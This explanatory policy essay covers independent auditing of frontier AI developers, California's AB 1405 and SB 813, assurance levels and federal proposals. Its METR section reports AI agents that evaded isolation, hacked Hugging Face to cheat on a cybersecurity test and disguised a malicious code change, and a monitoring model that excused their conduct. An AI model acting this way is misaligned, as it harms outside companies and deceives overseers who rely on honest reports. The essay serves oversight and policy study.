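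Whichever side is right, the dispute matters for AI because it shows that a separate auditor has to do more than approve whatever the compliance firm supplies. An auditor who only does that has a catch rate of zero. In the earlier example, a clean report would then leave the chance of a defect at 20%, which is worse than letting the compliance firm audit itself. The chance would still be 20% even if California registered the auditor and the auditor had a different owner and address from the compliance firm.

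### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR's investigation of OpenAI in summer 2026 raised a different problem. METR had not produced the evidence, but it used OpenAI's model to analyse that evidence, and copies of the model had taken part in the events under investigation.

In July, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack, mostly trying to learn how to cheat on a cybersecurity test that many of them could not pass honestly.

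Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 of free credit for using OpenAI's models. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). They did not have time to read all of this, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, for most of the analysis. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Nearly all the others ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not use.

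Evidence of a shared blind spot soon appeared. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The copy of Sol that summarised this episode did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Another copy, which METR asked to review the episode, said the first summary might have overstated the concern because the other agents had approved the change. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR saw no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one.

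METR handled some of the other evidence very well. To check whether OpenAI had given it all the relevant transcripts, METR picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor does the same kind of check by starting from the bed maker's shipping documents to look for missing invoices. OpenAI had supplied both sets of records, so the check could not rule out gaps in both, but METR didn't just take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were complete. An earlier set had contained only about 285 transcripts, and OpenAI provided far more after METR pointed out that set's limits.

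OpenAI kept considerable control over the outside investigation. It set the dates and agreed a list of seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how good its own investigation was. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it. METR also disclosed that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its judgement calls in drafting the report.

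METR's investigation was not an audit of OpenAI's own account of the attack. METR had not seen OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not confirm its claims, though a reader who noticed METR's name in the report could easily assume otherwise. In the report, OpenAI described METR's work as a "third-party assessment" and said it had engaged other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

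AB 1405's self-review clause would not cover an auditor in METR's position, because it concerns the auditor's own work and Sol was the auditee's product. SB 813, the Californian law on verification organisations, comes closer by requiring the state to consider an organisation's operational dependence on the company it assesses. A news item on the California State Senate's page *California is deciding who may verify AI* connects that law with the $400,000 of credits. The dependence was real, since METR wrote that a similar investigation in the same time would have been completely infeasible without AI.

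More credits would not have removed the blind spot, but a different model might have helped. If the investigators had given 50 of the transcripts to another company's model and had people read the passages where the two models disagreed, they could have estimated how often Sol understated bad behaviour. This will matter more as such incidents grow. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that relying on AI could weaken an investigation like this one.

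### Defences of self-review

Firms that want to do both jobs can point out that very few people understand how to test a frontier model. Suppose the only alternative is an accountant who has no access to a biologist and would catch perhaps 10% of defects. A clean report from that accountant leaves an 18.4% chance of a defect, slightly more than the 16.7% when the compliance firm audited its own test. A shortage of experts can therefore justify self-review, but only if every available outsider would do even worse.

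Developers can usually avoid that situation. If three firms are competent, a developer can hire one to test and still have two possible auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or consortia when no single organisation has all the expertise an audit needs. Either would help the accountant, as long as the biologist who joins the audit didn't work on the original test.

A large firm might instead assign the testing and the audit to separate teams. New people may notice what their colleagues missed, especially if they have different training and didn't help design the test. But the firm still loses if the audit finds a fault. If the second team notices 80% of defects and its managers let it report only half of those, the chance of a defect after a clean report is 13.0%, the same as for the completely candid firm that noticed only 40%. The second team may not notice more defects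 if both teams learned the same methods from the same manager, and METR's two copies of Sol are an extreme example of this similarity.

Under AB 1405, using separate teams to produce and audit evidence is no defence, because the bill defines an auditor as a person, partnership or corporation, and a corporation includes all its teams. Two companies with the same owner might try to avoid the rule by splitting the work between them. The ban on relationships that would impair objectivity should cover many such pairs, but the clause on self-review doesn't mention affiliates. Legislators or the state agency could easily close this gap.

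Disclosure costs much less. If the hospital knows the compliance firm audited its own test, it can treat the clean report as weak evidence. But disclosure doesn't make anyone find more defects, and the hospital has no good way to tell whether the right figure is 16.7% or 6%. A line saying that the auditor "also provides other services" would be nearly useless. METR's disclosures were much better because they were specific. A reader who knows that Sol tended to excuse the agents can discount the passages about their motives and still trust the count of messages.

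The disclosure also has to reach the people who rely on the audit. AB 1405 requires the report to describe the audit's limits and any material gaps in the evidence, but the auditor has to give the report only to the developer. In Illinois the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report, which lists the conflicts of the people who worked on the audit. A firm's earlier contract to run the developer's tests might not appear there unless the firm counts it as a conflict for its staff.

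Having a second firm repeat the work is the best of these defences. Suppose the second firm examines every test that the compliance firms passed and catches 80% of the remaining defects. The chance of a defect then falls from 16.7% to 3.8%. But the second firm alone would have reduced it to 4.8%. The compliance firms' audits of their own work lowered it by only one more percentage point, so the developer might as well hire the second firm as the auditor.

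Repeating a random fifth of the tests is cheaper, but finds only a fifth as many of the missed defects and leaves the chance at about 14.4%. Most of the benefit would have to come from deterrence, as it probably did in Gujarat, where auditors knew that someone might measure the same chimney again. A possible repeat check gives a firm a reason to report the faults it notices, but can't make it notice faults it is unable to detect.

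If the second firm sends the same 300 prompts to the same model, it will probably get about the same number of harmful answers, and everyone may feel reassured. But this won't show whether the compliance firm forgot about users who ask in small steps. To check that, the second firm has to be free to write its own prompts.

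## Who could do which part of the work

Writing new prompts for the biological test requires biologists and people who know how models behave, and few firms that are good at checking records employ either.

### Seven kinds of firm

Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm that could review whether a developer follows its safety framework. The table shows how they rated each kind for experience with compliance reviews and expertise in AI. They did not rate independence or capacity, and did not consider AI safety compliance firms, so the other entries in the table are rougher judgements.

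| Kind of firm | Audit experience | AI expertise | Main threat to independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | High | Low | Other services sold to the same client | Large, if they want the work |
| AI evaluation firms (METR, Apollo Research) | Low | High | Need for developers' goodwill | Small |
| Consultancies (McKinsey, Accenture) | Low | Low | Advice to the managers under review | Large |
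| AI audit firms (BABL AI, Holistic AI) | Medium | Medium | Dependence on one large client | Small |
| Security auditors (NCC Group, Mandiant) | Medium | Low | Security work already sold to the client | Moderate |
| Law firms (Latham & Watkins, Freshfields) | Medium | Low | Habit of defending clients | Large, but few technical staff |
| AI safety compliance firms | Varies | Varies | Having written or run what the auditor examines | Mostly small |

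The Big Four have the strongest record in this kind of checking, and they know how to protect secrets because they work for banks and defence companies. But they may not want the job, because a handful of AI developers is a tiny market for them and a bad audit could embarrass them. Homewood and colleagues also cite evidence that the quality of a Big Four audit depends partly on the partner in charge, and few partners know much about frontier AI.

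Requiring independence could narrow the choice further. In 2017 a Big Four firm audited the accounts of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so a listed developer probably already has one of the four as its financial auditor. If a second had helped write its safety framework and a third ran its internal audits, only the fourth would have no other business with the developer.

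Evaluation firms have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Homewood and colleagues, at least one of whom worked at METR, rated these firms' audit experience as low because the firms had never done a compliance review. That rating now seems slightly too low for METR, which has since caught a miscount in Anthropic's survey and tested whether OpenAI had handed over all the relevant transcripts. Capacity is a bigger concern, since METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for six days, and a yearly audit of a whole company would take much more staff time.

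Specialist AI audit firms can turn a vague policy into steps that somebody can check, but they mostly examine products built on other companies' models. Homewood and colleagues also rate these firms' ability to handle sensitive information as low. This matters because the auditor of a biological test may have to store requests that would help an attacker.

Security auditors are well suited to checking one part of a safety framework, the protection of model weights. Mandiant would have trouble doing such an audit because Google owns it. It could not independently audit Google, and OpenAI might not want a rival's subsidiary inspecting its security.

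Law firms know how to interview reluctant employees. Homewood and colleagues also see an advantage in legal privilege, which can keep communications between lawyer and client out of court, but this advantage is the developer's. The hospital in the invented case wants findings the developer can't keep to itself, so it should be wary of an audit that a company ran through its lawyers.

Consultancies seem to be the weakest candidates. They share the Big Four's lack of AI expertise without having their audit experience.

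AI safety compliance firms are hard to rate as a group because their skills differ. A firm that drafts safety frameworks may know the statutes very well but not know how to elicit a model's abilities, while a firm that runs tests may know how to elicit abilities but not know the statutes. Each firm can also audit fewer developers independently as its main business grows. A firm that had sold testing to four of six frontier developers could audit only the other two without reviewing its own work.

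For a compliance review, Homewood and colleagues suggest a Big Four accounting firm alone as the minimal option, and a Big Four firm with an evaluation firm or subject experts as the more ambitious options. For an adequacy evaluation, the evaluation firm should probably lead instead, with an accountant helping to check the records.

### What accountants are starting to sell

Each of the Big Four has set up a responsible AI team, according to Homewood and colleagues, though these teams don't usually work on frontier models. Some of the firms' services, such as Deloitte's help with "audit-ready evidence", are closer to a compliance firm's work than to an auditor's.

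The accounting profession has also started to combine its existing audits with technical tests. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard. It pairs a SOC 2 examination of a company's controls with AIUC-1 certification. The certification involves testing the company's AI agents, with new tests every quarter.

This is a sensible division of labour, and quarterly testing is much better than a yearly visit. But the hospital would not learn much from it about pathogens. The product is for companies that sell or use AI agents, and a SOC 2 report covers whether a company runs its computer systems properly. A frontier developer could control passwords and customer data very well and still have a model that helps somebody grow a virus.

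Desai, whose firm sells assurance, says that neither a background in technical evaluation nor one in assurance automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. This fits the ratings above.

PwC could therefore do much of the compliance audit in the invented case with its existing methods. It could trace the test log to the released version and establish who approved the release. Before giving an opinion on the 300 prompts, it would need to bring in a biologist and a professional model tester.

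### California's two schemes

California passed two laws in September 2026 that roughly separate these jobs. AB 1405 regulates people who audit compliance. SB 813 lets the state recognise organisations that can assess risk.

AB 1405, as reproduced by CalMatters, requires anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit from 2029 to first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. An auditor must provide its name and contact details, the laws it audits under, any certifications it holds and a description of its services in at most 500 words. It must also submit its standard operating procedure, which must refer to the standards it uses and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate.

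A firm with weak methods could register by describing them honestly, because registration doesn't involve an examination. The state's website must say that registration is not an endorsement. The law does require each audit team to have the necessary skills, and it lets anyone report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving the auditor a chance to fix or contest the problem.

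Registration could also be expensive. The Senate Appropriations Committee reported an estimate that running the scheme in the 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The enacted law lets the agency charge fees up to its reasonable costs. If the estimate still held, fees covered all of it and 40 firms registered, each would pay between $125,000 and $250,000 a year. A fee that size could keep out a ten-person evaluation firm, though PwC could easily afford it. The agency can charge less, and probably should.

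SB 813 is closer to the question of whether testing was sufficient. The text on GovBuddy defines an independent verification organisation (IVO) as an AI auditor that the agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in identifying the metrics and methods behind that assessment. The agency must publish its criteria by January 2028. Applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, so the agency will need someone who can tell a good benchmark from a bad one. The agency can consult academics, AI companies and other experts, and must set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing developers.

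Developers don't have to hire an IVO, but a developer that expects to be sued might pay for an audit. A court hearing a claim that a model caused harm may treat an audit under one of the identified standards as relevant, though not conclusive.

Under SB 813, an IVO must be an "AI auditor", which the law defines as somebody who conducts covered audits, and covered audits are about compliance controls. Read strictly, this would exclude an organisation like METR that only tests models and reviews safety arguments. But under another clause, IVOs do not have to audit compliance with state law in order to register. Legislators evidently wanted pure evaluators to be eligible, and the agency should say so in its criteria.

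An earlier version of SB 813 went further. According to an Assembly committee's July 2026 analysis, a seven-member commission would have written minimum compliance standards, covering what the law requires, and advanced safety standards, which IVOs would have applied. The advanced standards would have covered, among other things, whether a company's safeguards were adequate and whether the remaining risk was appropriate for the system's use.

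The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, infrastructure and everything else that uses AI. The objection was fair, although a commission confined to frontier models would have had a narrower job. The enacted law has no commission and requires neither kind of standard, so California will recognise experts in judging risk without having decided what counts as an adequate result. Two designated organisations could examine the same 300 prompts and use quite different criteria for whether the testing was sufficient.

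Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected, and that safety audits work best when expectations are defined. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's frontier AI law, likewise concludes that the state needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment.

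### Special treatment for accountants

Licensed accountants have to register under AB 1405 like other auditors, but the law treats them as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's standards. These include California's accountancy law and the AICPA's ethics code and assurance standards. Following these standards also meets the law's rules on the contents of the audit report, as long as the report addresses the subjects the law requires.

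Accountants argue that relying on their profession avoids building a second system next to one that works. *Building Trust in Emerging Systems* (2026), a policy paper from the state's association of accountants, CalCPA, lists the profession's existing licences, ethics rules, quality controls and regulator. It warns against allowing in providers that lack comparable oversight. CalCPA would benefit if the state sent more work to its members, but an accountant who signs a dishonest report can lose the right to practise, whereas a firm that loses its place on the AI registry could still sell any other AI service. The accountants' code also covers threats to independence that AB 1405 doesn't name, such as earning too much from one client.

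The argument is weaker on competence. AB 1405 requires the audit team to have any specialised expertise it needs, but this requirement is on the same list as the independence rules, and the law treats accountants as satisfying the whole list. The AICPA's code also requires professional competence, so accountants may not pretend to have expertise they lack. But the accounting profession will decide whether a team knew enough about biological testing, and it has little experience of judging that.

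The list also includes any further standards that the state agency adopts. If the agency learned in 2030 that auditors were failing to notice weak tests and tightened its rules, the change might not bind accountants. When the agency concludes that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

Accountants' independence rules are also under strain for reasons unrelated to AI. The University of San Diego's *California Board of Accountancy Kicks Off 2026 with New Leadership* (2026) reports that private equity investors have been buying into large accounting firms. Typically the investors own the side that sells tax and consulting services, while accountants own a separate firm that does the audits. Regulators are concerned that this arrangement may threaten auditors' independence. An investor could own both a compliance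 software company and an accounting firm's consulting side, and would then have an interest in how the audit firm treated the software.

The provision seems reasonable for independence, because accountants have detailed independence rules and someone enforces them. There is much less reason to extend it to technical skill. Legislators could fix this by removing competence and the agency's future standards from the list of requirements that accountants automatically satisfy, without changing the rest of the arrangement.

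### Sharing the work between firms

If no single firm has all the skills, several can work together. Homewood and colleagues describe three arrangements. A developer can hire each firm separately, hire a consortium under one contract, or hire a main firm that subcontracts work to the others. The Big Four already use subcontractors this way for specialised audits.

An invented example shows how much sharing the work could help. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have a defect in their testing. For 10, the defect is in the records, such as deleted prompts. For the other 10, it is in the test's design. An accounting firm catches 80% of the record defects but only 10% of the design defects. An evaluation firm catches 40% of the record defects and 80% of the design defects. Neither firm finds fault with sound testing.

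| Who does the checking | Defects missed | Chance of a defect after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm alone | 11 | 12.1% |
| Evaluation firm alone | 8 | 9.1% |
| Each firm checks what it is best at | 4 | 4.8% |
| Both firms check everything | 3 | 3.6% |

The last row assumes that the two firms' misses are unrelated. Even on that assumption, having both firms check everything is only slightly better than dividing the work, and it costs far more.

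Dividing the work creates a risk that Homewood and colleagues call blurred accountability. Suppose that 4 of the 10 record defects take some technical knowledge to spot, such as a tested model with the same name as the released one but different safeguards. The accounting firm and the evaluation firm each assume the other is checking for these. Together they now miss 7.2 defects on average, and the chance of a defect after a clean report rises to 8.3%, which removes nearly all the benefit of adding the accountants.

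Subcontracting deals with this best, because one firm signs the report and is responsible for any gap. But an accounting partner who can't follow the biologist's reasoning is less likely to notice that nobody checked the safeguards. And if the contract lets the accounting firm edit the biologist's conclusions, and the firm wants to keep the developer as a client, the biologist's independence doesn't help the hospital much.

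Separate reports avoid that problem. An accounting firm could give reasonable assurance that the developer ran the promised test on the released version. An evaluation firm could then write, under its own name, that the test does not establish a rate of harmful answers below 1%. The evaluator could rely on the accountants' check of the log and spend its time on the prompts. As long as there are agreed criteria for checking procedures but few for judging whether testing was sufficient, separate reports also keep a confident conclusion about procedures from making a tentative one about safety look stronger than it is.

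But a developer with two reports can advertise the more favorable one. Illinois will require it to publish a version of the compliance report but not to commission the evaluator's report. A hospital might see "substantially complied" on the developer's website and never learn that an evaluator doubted that the testing was sufficient. A simple remedy would be to state on the first page of the compliance report that it does not judge whether the testing was sufficient, and to say whether anyone else has.

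### The four assurance levels

A reader also needs to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to label this. The auditor's access should increase with the level, and the examples they give include model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The last column of the table applies this to the invented developer.

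| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Whether anyone can do it yet | What the auditor might need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the properties of one system, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes, this is the best current practice | The model, the test results and the developer's description of the test |
| AAL-2 | More about risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal | The above, plus original logs, approval records and private interviews |
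| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with few assumptions | No | The above, plus model internals and training and computing records, to look for versions nobody mentioned |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | No | A way to confirm that all these records are genuine |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 for the developers closest to the state of the art. An evaluation firm could probably reach AAL-1 alone. AAL-2 involves examining governance records and the company as a whole, so accountants' experience becomes useful at that level.

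The levels measure an auditor's confidence without specifying what the auditor is confident about. An auditor with every log and a dozen interviews could be nearly certain that the developer ran its 300 prompts but have no view on whether the prompts were any good. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover both questions and auditors to choose their own metrics instead of just validating the company's. Other firms could use the labels without adopting those conditions, so "AAL-2 compliance audit" would be a much more informative title than "AAL-2 audit" for an audit that only checks procedures.

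Deep access creates problems for the developer, and Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to limit them. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise material that no outsider is allowed to read. However, when METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to summarise agents' transcripts, the model tended to excuse the agents, which is a reason for some caution about using AI this way, especially if the developer supplies it.

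Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If the developer retrained its model a month after the audit, the finding about the biological test would lapse, but a finding about the safety officer's authority might remain valid. A yearly report that treats both findings the same way will be partly out of date for much of the year.

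### Who checks the auditors

Registration and assurance levels both depend on auditors describing their own work honestly. In financial auditing, the PCAOB inspects firms under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, every year if they have more than 100 listed clients and at least once every three years otherwise. Its inspectors review individual audits to see whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion.

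Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, with the government giving final approval to its standards. They also suggest accrediting firms by tier and speciality, so that a firm might qualify to audit the security of model weights but not biological testing. That would fit the uneven skills of the seven kinds of firm much better than a single licence.

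California has created only part of this. The agency that runs the AB 1405 registry may investigate when it receives a report of misconduct, and auditors must keep their evidence for ten years. But the law doesn't require anyone to review a sample of those files when nobody has complained. The people best placed to complain are often the auditor and the developer, and both may be content with a lenient audit. An employee of the audit firm might report misconduct, and AB 1405 protects employees who do.

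An inspector would have to compete with developers and auditors for the same few experts. This may be manageable with six large developers. A team of perhaps ten people could reopen two audits a year, which is enough for every auditor to expect an inspection within a few years. The team would need access to unredacted files, and getting that access would be politically harder than assembling a team of that size.

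The inspector would also need to be independent of politicians. The obvious place for it in the United States is the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. An inspector that answered to the White House might treat companies more leniently or harshly depending on whether the president liked them. A non-profit whose standards need government approval, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would give some protection against that.

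Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers. Such a body could write the technical standards that auditors lack, but it would be a poor choice to inspect the auditors, because developers would then have influence over whoever inspects their auditors.

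### The auditors promised to the White House

The market's first large test is due at the end of December 2026, when the six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors. The 29 September accord originally had no deadlines. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed to some on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

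The deadlines Stan sets out are in an odd order. Each company will form an internal safety monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December, but its minimum internal standards for those controls need not be in place until 31 January 2027. A company may therefore choose its auditor before it has settled the standards the auditor will check it against. This could work well if the auditor uses the time to object to standards that are too vague to check, but it becomes self-review if the auditor writes the standards.

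The accord doesn't define independence or say who qualifies as an auditor, as Desai points out. It also doesn't specify which of the two kinds of audit the companies have promised. According to Desai, they are to bring in "outside auditors or evaluators" to assess whether their controls work. "Work" could mean that staff carry out the controls, or that the controls would stop a disaster. One company could keep this promise by hiring PwC to check signatures, and another by hiring an evaluation firm to attack its model.

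None of the six appears to have named its auditor by 6 December. Before relying on any of these audits, a reader should find out what else the auditor sells to the developer and whether its contract lets it publish an unfavourable conclusion.

Publication has already caused disputes. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic said in September that they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies, and a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, listed conditions in response. A month later, Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarised a Reuters investigation that found both companies had tried to control what evaluators published. Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it made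 cuts to protect confidential information.

Some cuts to an audit report are legitimate, since nobody should publish instructions for making a pathogen. But a developer that can approve the whole report can also remove a finding that its test was too weak. The contract could let the developer remove specific secrets and let the auditor state publicly whether the cuts affected the conclusions.

### Proposals in Congress

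Federal law could settle some of what the accord leaves open. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, a federal centre would license IVOs, set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest, and discipline those that broke the rules. Each large developer would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year.

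The IVO would verify that the developer complied with the Act and also assess whether its safety framework, governance and risk reduction were adequate. This is the clearest demand for an adequacy evaluation in any of these texts. Because one organisation would need both an accountant's and an evaluator's skills, the licence would probably go to consortia or to firms that subcontract. Under the draft, the centre would oversee the auditors. It would receive their results and could suspend a licence.

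Rubio-Licht reports that Trahan is also behind the FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the act would turn independent verification into a field that attracts engineers, security researchers and auditors. Insurers might follow, because they have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risk. The act has not become law. A new profession could grow under it, but its members would also need agreed criteria for judging whether a developer had tested enough.

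In June, Anthropic published its own proposal, which the Assembly committee's analysis also summarises. A developer would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted risk report and the company's most capable models, and could question the company about them. The evaluator would then publish a review covering whether the report's information was adequate, its analysis rigorous and its redactions appropriate, and whether the evaluator disagreed with any of the main claims.

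This is an adequacy evaluation much like METR's reviews of Anthropic, and in some ways it requires more than Illinois does. A compliance auditor could find that a developer had published its risk report on time, while Anthropic's evaluator would have to say whether the report was right. The proposal also says that evaluators should generally be free to publish anything except confidential information, including concerns about how the developer behaved during the review. That freedom is hard to reconcile with the power to approve new evaluators' reports that Anthropic acknowledged in October.

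Anthropic also suggested that the government explore licensing evaluators and arrange pooled funding for them. Either would help with the shortage of qualified firms, though slowly. Licensing can keep out bad evaluators within a year or two, but training enough good ones to examine every frontier developer will take longer. The six companies have promised to hire their evaluators by December 31.
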